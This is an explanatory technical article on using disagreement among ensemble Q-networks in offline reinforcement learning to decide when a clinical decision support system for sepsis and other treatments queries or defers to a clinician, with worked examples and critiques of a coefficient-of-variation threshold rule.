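# Ensemble disagreement as a signal for referring clinical decisions to human experts

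## Value estimates, ensembles and asking a clinician

Clinical decision support systems are programs that recommend a diagnosis or treatment for an individual patient. Developers can train an ensemble of several models, called members, for the same task. The distance between the members' outputs for the same patient is their disagreement, or spread. When the disagreement is large, the system sends a request, called a query, to a clinician.

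When a patient with sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill, still has low blood pressure after a first infusion of fluid, the clinician can give more fluid or start a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) explain in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* that too little circulating blood volume calls for fluid, blood vessels that have lost their tone call for a vasopressor, and a patient may have both problems at once. Guidelines leave room for judgement. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) suggests fluid first and a vasopressor if the low pressure persists, but rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. For patients who have had 30 mL of fluid per kilogram and still have poor circulation, it accepts either liberal or restrictive use of further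 fluid. *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and Howe, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 1,000 patients between the two approaches. Fluid on the lungs was more common with the larger volumes (5.0% against 0.6%), but the median patient in each group spent 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. These equal medians do not show which approach is better for a particular patient.

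Suppose now that five models score both options for this patient, with these invented figures:

| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More fluid | 6.1 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Vasopressor | 9.5 | 2.0 | 8.8 | 3.1 | 8.6 | 6.4 |

A system that chooses the treatment with the higher mean score would start the vasopressor, which leads fluid by 0.4. But two of the five ensemble members rank fluid higher, and the vasopressor scores range from 2.0 to 9.5, while the fluid scores hardly vary. A system with a disagreement rule would probably send this case to a clinician.

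### What the scores mean

The scores are value estimates, or Q-values. In *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation*, Qin, Sood and colleagues (2026) define a Q-value as the predicted long-term clinical benefit of giving a certain treatment to a patient in a certain state of health. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, and it has four parts.

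The state is a list of numbers that describes the patient at one moment. Nanayakkara and colleagues, who built a sepsis system from intensive-care records, used 41 numbers: age, gender and weight, vital signs, organ-failure scores, laboratory values, and some quantities that the records don't show and their model infers. The action is the treatment. Their system chooses every hour from nine combinations of three fluid levels and three vasopressor levels, where one level of each is "none". The reward is a number that grades what follows. It is +15 if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies, with small hourly amounts before then, such as −0.125 when the organ-failure score rises by one point. The discount factor, γ, is a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.99, the value that Qin and colleagues use, a reward of 15 that arrives 24 steps from now counts as 11.8.

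Put together, the Q-value of treatment *a* in state *s* is an expectation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from state s and treatment a

The expectation averages over everything that might happen to the patient afterwards, assuming that a fixed rule, the policy, chooses all later treatments. If we ignore the discount and the small hourly rewards, a Q-value of 6.0 on the ±15 scale corresponds roughly to a 70% chance of survival, since 0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × 15 = 6. The vasopressor scores in the table then correspond to survival chances of about 57% to 82%.

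No hospital record contains a Q-value. A record contains one course of treatment and one outcome, so the system has to work the values out, and it does so one step at a time. Each recorded hour supplies a state *s*, a treatment *a*, a reward *r* and the state *s′* one hour later. The update, as Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, write it, is

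Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

where α is a small step size and, in the common method called Q-learning, *a′* is whichever treatment has the highest Q-value in the new state. Say the current estimate for "more fluid" is 6.0. In one record the organ-failure score rose by a point after fluid (r = −0.125), and the best Q-value an hour later was 5.0. The term in square brackets, the target, is then −0.125 + 0.99 × 5.0 = 4.825, and with α = 0.1 the estimate drops from 6.0 to 5.88. Only the last hour of a stay has a target free of guesswork, because nothing follows it except the +15 or −15. From there the information travels backwards through the records, hour by hour. With a neural network in place of a table, training adjusts the network's weights to narrow the squared gap between estimate and target, but the principle is the same: nearly every Q-value rests on a later Q-value,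 and inherits its errors.

### Why records alone cannot settle the matter

Most reinforcement learning works by trial and error. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a half-trained policy should not be allowed to experiment on patients, so it has to be trained on physicians' existing treatment histories, an approach called offline reinforcement learning. They explain that this is difficult because it requires answering "what if" questions. To improve on the physicians, a policy must sometimes choose differently from them, but the records show only what happened after the choices the physicians made.

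The update rule makes this worse because its search for the best *a′* covers all nine treatments, including any that no physician gave to a patient in that state. The network still estimates a value for such a treatment by extrapolating from the nearest examples in the data. If the estimate is too high, the search tends to select it, and the update passes it back to earlier states. Fujimoto and colleagues call this extrapolation error. A program that learns a video game by playing it would eventually try the overrated move, do badly, and lower the estimate. An offline program learns only from recorded data, so it cannot make this correction.

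Their remedy is to keep the policy close to the data support, meaning the combinations of patient state and treatment that the training records contain. Qin and colleagues adopt a version of this by restricting their offline policy to treatments that a model of clinicians' past behaviour rates as sufficiently likely in the patient's state. The restriction removes the most extreme extrapolations, but it still allows treatments that only a handful of similar patients received, for which the value estimates are weak but not absurd. An ensemble is supposed to help with these cases, because training draws its members towards the same value where records are plentiful but leaves them room to disagree where records are sparse.

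Ensemble members can disagree, but they don't have to. They normally all learn from the same records, with the same variables and the same reward, so a flaw in any of these can produce a shared error, where every member is wrong in the same direction. Nanayakkara and colleagues mention one possible source, which is that their data do not show when a family decided, after talking to the physician, to stop extraordinary measures. Networks trained on these data cannot tell a death after such a decision from a death after too little treatment, however many networks the ensemble has.

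### How to make the members differ

Two training runs with the same data, starting weights and order of examples would produce the same network, so developers have to add randomness somewhere.

The simplest way to make ensemble members differ is to start training each one from different random weights. Many different settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, so different starts produce different networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) use this method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They train every member on the whole dataset, with its own random starting weights and its own shuffling of the examples, and recommend five members by default. Qin and colleagues also use five independently trained Q-networks.

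An older technique, bootstrap resampling, varies the data. Each member trains on a sample drawn with replacement from the records, as large as the original set, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. The chance that a given record appears in a sample of size N is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 63% for large N. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues avoid the bootstrap for neural networks because each member loses more than a third of the distinct examples and the random start already provides variety. Nanayakkara and colleagues still chose resampling, and trained 25 networks on 25 samples, each substantially smaller than the full dataset. They wanted to estimate how far the learned values depend on which patients happened to be in the records, and random starts alone do not vary the patients.

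The third method saves computing. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, trained one large network that splits near its output into several "heads", each with its own Q-values. The heads share most of their weights, so training them takes little more computation than training a single network, but they are less diverse than separate networks. In the large-scale runs, all ten heads learned from all the data, so there was no bootstrapping and the heads differed only because of their random starting weights. The researchers suggest that this may be enough for Q-values in particular because each head computes its targets from its own earlier estimates, so a small difference at the start can grow during training. When a clinician sees the heads disagree, the cause may therefore be thin data, but it may also be random starting differences that training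 amplified.

More variety among ensemble members is not always better. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cite Leo Breiman's upper bound on the error of an ensemble of decision trees, which depends on the strength of the individual trees and the correlation between them. Members should be as uncorrelated as possible while each remains accurate. A badly trained member also adds disagreement, but referring cases because of it would waste a clinician's time.

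### Two kinds of uncertainty

In the fluid row of the table, all five members estimate a value close to 6.0, or roughly a 70% chance of survival. They agree, but on a treatment after which about three patients in ten would die. In the vasopressor row, the members disagree about the chance of survival.

The uncertainty in the fluid row is aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance in the outcome and would remain even if the right model were known. Two patients with identical readings and treatment can have different outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, for instance because few patients of this type received the drug, and more records could reduce it. *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (Festor, Luise and colleagues, 2021) treats high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty as a warning to watch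 the patient closely, because the course of the illness is hard to foresee. It treats high epistemic uncertainty as a reason to put little weight on the recommendation and seek a human opinion.

To separate the two, Festor and colleagues have the model predict quantiles across the whole range of possible outcomes (the value that the worst tenth of outcomes stay below, the worst fifth, and so on) instead of the average outcome. They also consider many plausible versions of the model's parameters. The epistemic part is the variance between versions at each quantile, averaged over all the quantiles. The aleatoric part is how far apart the quantiles lie after the versions are averaged at each one.

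Each member of an ensemble of ordinary Q-networks estimates only the expected return, which averages over chance outcomes, so the spread between members is at best a measure of epistemic uncertainty. That mostly suits the decision to ask a clinician, who can sometimes supply knowledge that the records lack but cannot remove the randomness in outcomes.

### What a query is for

"Ask a clinician" can mean several things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

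A system may query a clinician to collect a label for further training. In Qin and colleagues' system, clinicians can enter a treatment label and the outcome they expect through a web page, but no clinician did so in the experiments, and a previously trained outcome model supplied the answers. In an earlier version of the work, *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (Qin, Yu and Wang, 2025), the answered case goes into a store of labelled examples and can trigger another round of training. The system also waits until it has a batch of uncertain cases and then selects a varied subset, so an answer may come too late for the patient who prompted the question and help only later patients. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues, 2018) uses queries in a similar way outside medicine. Its program asks an expert which action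 to take, and training then pushes the Q-value of the expert's action above the others by a set margin.

In theory, a system's mistakes can be bounded more tightly if an expert labels the cases the system itself runs into. Levine and colleagues consider a policy that learns to copy correct decisions from a fixed dataset and errs at a small rate ε on cases like those in the data. Over H successive decisions, the best available bound on the number of mistakes grows with H²ε, because one wrong decision can lead to a state that the data do not cover, where more wrong decisions follow. If an expert also labels the states that the policy's own choices lead to, the bound grows only with Hε.

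A query may instead be a request for a second opinion. The recommendation stays on the screen, marked as doubtful, and the clinician weighs it against their own judgement. Festor and colleagues sketch such an interface for sepsis that shows a confidence score with each suggested dose. The clinician can ignore the suggestion with or without a query, so the query changes only how much attention the case receives.

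A query can also hand the decision to the clinician, which is deferral in the strict sense. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, built a system that either outputs a diagnosis or defers the patient to a human expert, who may have further information or experience. The system decides the remaining cases alone, so no clinician is there to catch its errors.

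Requesting a label and deferring a decision call for different cases. A label is most useful when it will improve many future estimates, so an unusual but informative patient is a good choice. Deferral helps only when the clinician is more likely than the system to be right, which disagreement among the ensemble members does not imply. If a treatment is missing from the records because nobody at the hospital uses it, the clinician may also have little basis for judging it.

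The uses also have separate origins. Deferral goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition. In papers of 1957 and 1970, he showed that a classifier should decline to answer when the probability of its best guess falls below a threshold that depends on the penalties for an error and for a rejection. Chow's rule needs only one model. The use of disagreement goes back to query by committee, which H. Sebastian Seung, Manfred Opper and Haim Sompolinsky proposed in 1992. Several learners train on the same examples, and the next example to label is one on which they disagree. Osband and colleagues brought ensembles to deep Q-learning in 2016 with nearly the opposite aim from the clinical one. Their program picked one head at random at the start of each game and followed it to the end, so that differences between heads led it to explore. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues then introduced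 deep ensembles, a general method for estimating the uncertainty of neural networks. By 2018 Chen and colleagues had built a program that asked an expert when its heads disagreed.

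## How disagreement is turned into a query

An ensemble of five models gives five estimates of each treatment's value. To decide whether to ask a clinician, a system has to reduce these estimates to one number and compare it with a threshold. Qin and colleagues published a rule for this in 2025 and kept it in their 2026 system. It uses the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by the absolute value of their mean. The rule is simple to compute, but some of its steps can make the system ask about the wrong patients.

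### From five estimates to one number

For each treatment, the system takes the estimates Q₁ to Q₅ from its five Q-networks and computes

μ = (Q₁ + … + Q₅) / 5

σ = √( [ (Q₁ − μ)² + … + (Q₅ − μ)² ] / 4 )

CV = σ / (|μ| + ε), with ε = 0.00000001

The tiny ε only prevents division by zero. The system then takes the largest CV among the treatments and applies the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which maps any positive number to a value between 0 and 1. The system sends a query if the result is above 0.2.

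For the sepsis patient in the earlier table, the fluid scores have a mean of 6.0 and a standard deviation of 0.27, so their CV is 0.05. The vasopressor scores have a mean of 6.4 and a standard deviation of 3.55, so their CV is 0.56. The tanh of the larger CV is 0.50, and the system sends a query to a clinician.

The coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is attractive because it has no unit. If the developers multiplied every reward by ten, the standard deviation and the mean would both grow tenfold, and the CV would stay the same.

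The tanh is not needed to decide when to ask an expert. It always rises when its input rises, so comparing tanh(CV) with 0.2 triggers the same queries as comparing the CV itself with 0.203.

The system used by Qin and colleagues can also query an expert for reasons other than disagreement. A safety rule requires an expert's opinion whenever a simulated patient's oxygen saturation falls below 0.80. When the system runs a policy without an ensemble, it replaces the CV with the variance of the patient's state, divided by the largest such variance in the data, and keeps the threshold of 0.2. This normalized variance describes the patient's readings, not whether models agree.

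### Collecting cases into a batch

A case above the threshold goes into a buffer. Once the buffer holds *k* cases, the system selects a batch of *k* that differ from one another. It multiplies the distance between two patients' states by the uncertainty score, which favours uncertain cases that are far from those it has already picked. When two patients are nearly identical, a clinician's answer about one makes an answer about the other less useful for training.

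The tanh limits the weights. Every case in the buffer has a score between 0.2 and 1, so the most uncertain case counts at most five times as much as the least uncertain one. With raw CVs, a case with a CV of 7 would count about 34 times as much as a borderline one, and distance would hardly matter.

The description gives the buffer and the batch the same size, *k*. If the system selects as soon as the buffer holds *k* cases, it has to take all of them, so the preference for variety has no effect. The preference can affect the selection only if more than *k* cases accumulate first.

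Batching can make patients wait a long time. If one decision in ten exceeds the threshold and the batch size is 20, the buffer takes about 200 decisions to fill, and the first patient in it waits through nearly all of them. A system that defers decisions to clinicians would have to send each case immediately.

### The zero point of the reward

The most serious flaw is in the division by the mean. Here are two invented sets of estimates for the same treatment:

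| Estimates | Mean | Standard deviation | CV | Query? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 9, 10, 10 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.07 | No |
| 1, 2, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | Yes |

The members disagree by the same amount in both rows. The second row is simply the first with 9 subtracted from every estimate, and a developer could cause that subtraction without changing anything about the medicine. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, treatment continues without end, and the developer subtracts 0.09 from every reward. Each value then falls by

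0.09 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.09 / (1 − 0.99) = 9

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding a constant *c* to every reward moves every value by *c*/(1 − γ), which leaves the differences between the treatments' values unchanged. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) points out that a policy that picks the highest value depends only on those differences. The system would therefore recommend the same treatment as before, with the same ensemble disagreement, but it would now interrupt a clinician.

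Subtracting the average reward from each reward can change a state's value greatly. In an example from Naik and colleagues, a process loops through three states and earns a reward of 3 on one of the three steps, so the average reward is 1. At a discount factor of 0.99, one state's value is 99.99 before the subtraction and −0.01 after it. If the estimates of five ensemble members had a standard deviation of 0.71 around these values, their coefficient of variation (CV) would be 0.007 in the first case and 71 in the second.

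The result is exact only if treatment continues forever. With 50 steps left, subtracting 0.09 per step lowers value estimates from around 10 to about 6.4, and the CV rises only from 0.07 to 0.11. A shift can also change which treatment is best if treatments affect how long the process lasts. Naik and colleagues describe a program that loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding one point to every step makes all rewards zero, so the program is no longer rewarded for reaching the goal sooner. In Qin and colleagues' simulator, very low oxygen ends a patient's course early, so subtracting a constant from every reward would make an early end look less bad.

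Retraining a network on shifted rewards may also change how it ranks treatments, even where the correct ranking stays the same. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) shows that shifting the rewards has the same effect as starting the network from different initial values. Raising every reward makes the untrained estimates low by comparison, so the program becomes less likely to choose treatments absent from the data.

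The 2025 version of the clinical system is prone to this problem because Qin and colleagues standardise the rewards, subtracting the average reward in the training data from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation. The division does not affect the CV, but the subtraction moves the zero point to the average of the training records. If a policy does about as well as the clinicians in those records, its values scatter around zero, and the CV becomes large for patients with average prospects.

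Scaling the query threshold to the size of the mean estimate can draw attention away from the sickest patients. For a patient whose mean estimate is 1, a standard deviation of just over 0.2 triggers a query. For a patient with a very poor outlook and a mean estimate of −20, the standard deviation has to exceed 4, which is 20 times the first patient's threshold.

It is hard to tell how much this mattered in Qin and colleagues' experiments. Their policy does much better than the average of the records, with a mean return of about 38 on simulated patients, so many of its values are probably well above zero. But values shrink towards the end of a patient's course, when few rewards remain, and the CV then rises unless the disagreement shrinks too. The meaning of 0.2 also changes whenever the policy improves.

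Two earlier studies of self-driving vehicles used the same measure but needed very different thresholds. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, trained ten networks to drive a truck on a simulated motorway. The truck earned up to 1 point at every step for driving fast, so values could approach 100. The CV of the chosen action settled at around 0.01, and they set the threshold at 0.02. Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, gave 1 point for crossing an intersection and took 1 away for a collision. The CV settled at around 0.04, with one case in a hundred above 0.15, and they set the threshold at 0.2. The two tasks differ in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole tenfold difference, but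 a threshold chosen for one system can't simply be reused in another.

The CV works better for quantities with a natural zero. Sahlsten, Jaskari and colleagues (2023), in *Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification for image segmentation with probabilistic deep learning*, had five networks outline throat tumours on scans and computed the CV of the tumour volumes. Zero volume means no tumour, whatever scale a developer chooses, so a 10% difference means the same on every scan. Of the five measures they compared, the CV was the best at picking out scans to refer. But it misses disagreement about location, because two networks that outline equally large tumours in different places have a CV of zero.

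### The maximum over treatments

The rule takes the largest CV among all the treatments, including those that no clinician would consider. Suppose the system also scores giving the sepsis patient neither fluid nor a vasopressor, and the members estimate its value at 0.2, −0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and −0.2. All five estimates are far below those for either treatment. The standard deviation is 0.29, about the same as for fluid. But the mean is only 0.04, so the CV is 7.2, and this option would trigger a query even if the members agreed perfectly about everything else.

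Qin and colleagues restrict their offline policy to treatments with enough support in the data, but their query rule, as written, has no such restriction. It covers all 5 treatments in the simulator and all 47 treatment combinations in their ovarian cancer data. Many of these combinations must be rare, since the three most common account for 70% of the recorded treatments. Ensemble members can disagree most about treatments with few records, so the maximum disagreement will often be about one of these.

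A longer list of treatments also produces more false alarms. If each treatment independently had a 1% chance of crossing the threshold by accident, the chance of at least one crossing would be 5% with 5 treatments and 38% with 47. The true increase is probably smaller because the estimates come from the same networks and so are not independent.

The driving systems apply the threshold to each action separately. The vehicle takes the action with the highest mean value among those with a CV below the threshold, and uses a fallback such as hard braking only if no action qualifies. In one of the motorway tests by Hoel and colleagues, a car approached the truck from behind at 55 metres per second in the next lane. Changing lanes had the highest estimated value, but its CV was above 0.025, over the threshold of 0.02. Staying in the lane and braking gently had a CV of about 0.015, so the truck did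 that until the car had passed. Under a maximum rule, the lane change would have triggered the alarm even though the truck had a safe and familiar alternative. In another test, with a stopped vehicle ahead, the CVs for changing lanes were orders of magnitude larger than those for staying in the lane.

There is a case for also checking disagreement on treatments other than the recommended one. A treatment with a mean of 5 and estimates between 1 and 11 might be better than one that every ensemble member scores at 6, but a rule that checks only the recommended treatment would never trigger a query about it. If the query is meant to collect labels, such a treatment is worth learning about. A reasonable compromise would be to take the maximum disagreement only over treatments that have data support and that at least one member ranks first.

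### The error from using only five members

If the developers trained thousands of networks in the same way, the standard deviation of their estimates would settle at some true value. Five networks give only a rough estimate of that value. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, 4 times the measured variance divided by the true variance follows a chi-squared distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, so it lies between 0.484 and 11.14 in 95% of cases. Dividing these limits by 4 and taking square roots gives the range in the table, and the same calculation works for other ensemble sizes.

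| Members | Measured standard deviation as a multiple of the true one (95% of cases) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.16 to 1.92 |
| 5 | 0.35 to 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.55 to 1.45 |
| 25 | 0.72 to 1.28 |

With five members, the measured spread may be a third of the true spread or more than one and a half times as large. If we treat the mean as exact, a treatment with a true CV of 0.15, below the threshold, still triggers a query about 12% of the time, and one with a true CV of 0.30 fails to trigger a query about 23% of the time. These figures also assume that scores are normally distributed. The vasopressor scores in the sepsis example instead form two clusters, one near 9 and one between 2 and 3, and five members can easily miss one of them.

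These errors may not average out over many patients, because the same five networks score everyone. If those networks happen to be unusually alike, the system may understate disagreement for a whole group of similar patients.

*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) compared ensembles of 3, 10 and 30 networks driving a vehicle through a simulated intersection. The number of networks made little difference to how well the vehicle drove in familiar traffic, but larger ensembles estimated uncertainty more accurately when other cars drove faster than in training. Larger ensembles also take longer to train. Ten networks took 72 hours on a desktop computer, compared with 12 hours for one.

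### Would the decision change?

Even a perfectly measured CV does not show whether the disagreement matters for the choice of treatment. For a second invented patient, five members score treatment A at 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, and treatment B at 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. They disagree widely about how well the patient will do, but all score A one point above B. The table compares this patient with the sepsis patient, for whom two of the five members preferred fluid. The first four rows describe only the treatment with the highest mean.

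| Measure | Sepsis patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| CV | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Variance | 12.6 | 10.0 |
| Mutual information, in bits | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| Average distance between predicted outcome distributions | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Gap between the two best treatments: mean and standard deviation | 0.4 and 3.5 | 1.0 and 0 |
| Members who prefer the top treatment | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The first four measures hardly distinguish the two patients, because they reflect only whether the numbers are uncertain. Qin and colleagues' rule would send a query for both. The last two rows show whether the decision might change and clearly separate the patients.

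Plain variance avoids the problem with the zero point, because subtracting the same number from every estimate leaves it unchanged. But it depends on the scale of the rewards, so multiplying them all by ten increases the variance a hundredfold. Hoel and colleagues had moved from the coefficient of variation to variance by 2021, and they note that the threshold has to fit the size of the rewards.

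Mutual information comes from models that predict probabilities. It builds on entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is. A coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has 0. As Sahlsten and colleagues define the terms, predictive entropy is the entropy of the members' average prediction, and expected entropy is the average of the members' separate entropies. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus expected entropy, and it measures disagreement. Converted to chances of survival, the vasopressor scores have a predictive entropy of 0.864 bits and an expected entropy of 0.825, so their mutual information is 0.039. The fluid scores have a higher predictive entropy, 0.881 bits, but their mutual information is only 0.0002. A system that used predictive entropy would therefore rate fluid as slightly more uncertain, even though the members agree on it. Expected entropy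 ignores disagreement, and it was the worst of the five measures for referring tumour scans.

How entropy relates to the decision depends on what the probabilities refer to, which here is survival. If each member instead votes on the best treatment, the three-to-two split for the sepsis patient has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and the unanimous vote for the second patient has an entropy of zero.

When ensemble members predict quantiles of the outcome, their predictions can also be compared quantile by quantile. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) averages the differences between two members across the quantiles. If the only outcomes are +15 and −15, this distance is the difference between the two Q-values. It adds information when members agree on the average but not on the risk.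 If one member predicts an outcome of exactly 0 and another predicts an even chance of +15 or −15, their Q-values are identical, but the distance between the distributions is 15. The paper also tests a version that compares only the members' averages over the worst outcomes, which seems closer to what a doctor would worry about.

They average these measures over all actions, whereas Qin and colleagues take the maximum. Averaging has the opposite weakness, because it can hide strong disagreement about a single treatment. If the members were as divided about one treatment as they are about the vasopressor, and as close on 46 others as they are on fluid, the average distance would rise only from 0.34 to 0.42, even though the system might recommend the disputed treatment.

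The system measures the gap by subtracting one treatment's score from the other's within each member and calculating the spread of the results. For the sepsis patient, the vasopressor's lead over fluid is 3.4, −3.8, 2.4, −2.9 and 2.9. The mean lead of 0.4 is much smaller than the standard deviation of 3.5. The subtraction has to happen within each member. Abouelazm and colleagues estimate the probability that one action is better than another, but they treat the two sets of estimates as independent. For the second patient, their method would put the chance that A is better at 59%, although all five members score A higher, because it doesn't account for the fact that a member with a high score for A has a correspondingly high score for B.

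Votes are the simplest measure, and neither the zero point nor the scale of the reward affects them. But they ignore how much is at stake. If three members score A 0.1 higher than B and two score B 0.1 higher than A, the vote is as split as for the sepsis patient, but the choice hardly matters. A system can account for the stakes by calculating how much value the recommendation gives up according to each member's scores. Choosing the vasopressor over fluid loses 3.8 points by member 2's scores, 2.9 by member 4's, and nothing by the other three members' scores. The average loss is 1.34 points, or about 4.5 percentage points of survival. For the second patient it is zero. This calculation uses the same ten scores as the CV, so a developer could switch to it without training another network.

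## What the mathematics says disagreement measures

A query rule assumes that ensemble members disagree more when they are more likely to be wrong. For squared error, an exact identity links disagreement to error, and it holds for each patient separately:

(ensemble mean − truth)² = average of (member − truth)² − average of (member − ensemble mean)²

The last average is the variance of the members' estimates. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) traces the identity to a 1995 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby. The derivation splits each member's error into the member's deviation from the ensemble mean and the mean's deviation from the truth, then squares and averages. The cross term vanishes because the members' deviations from the ensemble mean average to zero.

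Suppose five members estimate a treatment's value at 8, 9, 10, 9 and 9, and the true value is 3. The ensemble mean is 9, so its squared error is 36. The members' squared errors are 25, 36, 49, 36 and 36, which average 36.4, and the variance of their estimates is 0.4. This matches the identity, since 36 = 36.4 − 0.4. Every member overrates the treatment by between 5 and 7 points, but the variance measures only the small differences between their estimates. The CV is 0.08, well below Qin and colleagues' threshold, so their rule would not send a query. If the true value were 9, the estimates and the CV would be the same, but the ensemble's error would be zero.

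Large disagreement proves that some members are wrong. Rearranging the identity shows that the members' average squared error equals the ensemble's squared error plus the variance, so it is at least as large as the variance. In the sepsis example, the vasopressor scores have a variance of 10.1 (dividing by 5, as the identity requires), so the members' root-mean-square error is at least 3.2 points whatever the drug's true value. Their mean of 6.4 could still be exactly right. When members agree, the variance is small, but they may all be wrong by a similar amount.

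*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) shows that this identity is the familiar bias-variance decomposition, applied to a fixed set of models. Imagine retraining a model endlessly on the same records with fresh random choices. The bias is the gap between the average of all those estimates and the truth, and the variance is their scatter. An ensemble of M independently trained members then has an expected squared error of

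bias² + variance / M

The spread estimates the variance and contains no information about the bias. If the bias were zero for every patient, a patient with twice the spread would have twice the typical error, and a query rule would work as intended. With a bias of 6 and a variance of 0.5, the expected squared error is 36.1 for an ensemble of five members and 36.0005 for one of a thousand. Disagreement can therefore find errors only if the bias is small, or if it is large for the same patients as the variance.

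Members can also learn to predict their own errors through an extra output for variance, as in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' deep ensembles. According to *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026), this output learns roughly how large the member's squared errors are on nearby training examples, whatever causes them. It may therefore detect some errors that all members share, such as those that occur when every network is too simple to fit the data. But it measures error against the recorded answers, so it cannot detect when those answers are misleading.

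### Uncertainty that more records do not remove

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows with a small example that whether more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from. Cases fall into two regions, and all the training data come from the first, where every outcome is a fair coin flip. Outcomes in the second region all equal a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and has no effect on the first region. The task is to predict an outcome in the second region.

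A clinical example is a drug that either cures every child or fails in every child, when nobody knows which. In adults it works half the time, at random. A hospital with records only of adults has one bit of uncertainty about the next child's outcome, whether it has ten records or ten million. None of this uncertainty is aleatoric, because anyone who knew whether the drug works in children could predict the outcome with certainty, and treating one child would reveal this.

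Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind can reduce and a part that only data from a different source can reduce. The boundary between the two is gradual in practice. Suppose the drug works in either 90% or 10% of children, and one record in 10,000 is a child's. A sample of 7,800 records would then include fewer than one child on average, and Young's bound implies that it would leave, on average, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty.

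In an ensemble that represented this uncertainty faithfully, half the members would predict a 90% chance of success for a child and half would predict 10%. Young proves that training can remove this disagreement. The theorem applies to models trained on many simulated versions of a problem to make the best prediction from whatever dataset they receive. For the child, the prediction with the lowest expected penalty is 50%. If this best prediction is unique, the networks can represent it, and training converges to it, then every member predicts 50% and the disagreement falls to zero. In Young's experiment with ensembles of eight small networks, the true uncertainty stayed at 0.53 bits, while the measured disagreement fell from 0.33 bits after 10 training steps to 0.0005 bits after 30,000.

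### Disagreement that comes from the starting weights

A clinical ensemble usually trains on one fixed dataset. Young has a separate theorem for this situation, which covers linear models with more weights than records. Such models can fit the records perfectly in many ways. In a minimal example, a model predicts benefit as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and every recorded patient has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and a benefit of 5. Training moves w₁ to 5 in every member. Because x₂ is always 0, training doesn't change w₂, which stays at its random starting value, with a standard deviation of α. Two new patients, A and B, both have x₁ = 1, but A has x₂ = 0.5 and B has x₂ = 2.

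| Starting scale α | Spread for patient A | Spread for patient B | Queries at a threshold of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | None |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.6 | B |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | A and B |

The developer chooses α as a technical setting, and in this example α alone determines which patients reach a clinician. In general, the variance for a patient with features x is α²‖Px‖², where Px is the part of x in directions that the records do not cover. The formula does not include the recorded outcomes, so the members would disagree by the same amount if every recorded patient had done badly.

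An ensemble can rank patients correctly by uncertainty even when its spread is the wrong size. Patient B has four times patient A's spread at every α. If the true w₂ is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ, the correct uncertainties are 0.5τ for patient A and 2τ for patient B, so the ranking is right but each spread is wrong by a factor of α/τ. Young tested this with 60 features, 20 records and ensembles of 256 members. The measured variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%, and it equalled the true uncertainty only where α equalled τ.

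Even the ranking of patients depends on every unrecorded direction being equally uncertain. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1 for w₂ and 10 for w₃, the weight on a third unrecorded feature. A patient with x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0.5 then has a true uncertainty of 5, compared with 2 for patient B. But if both weights start at the same scale, the ensemble ranks this patient as less uncertain than B.

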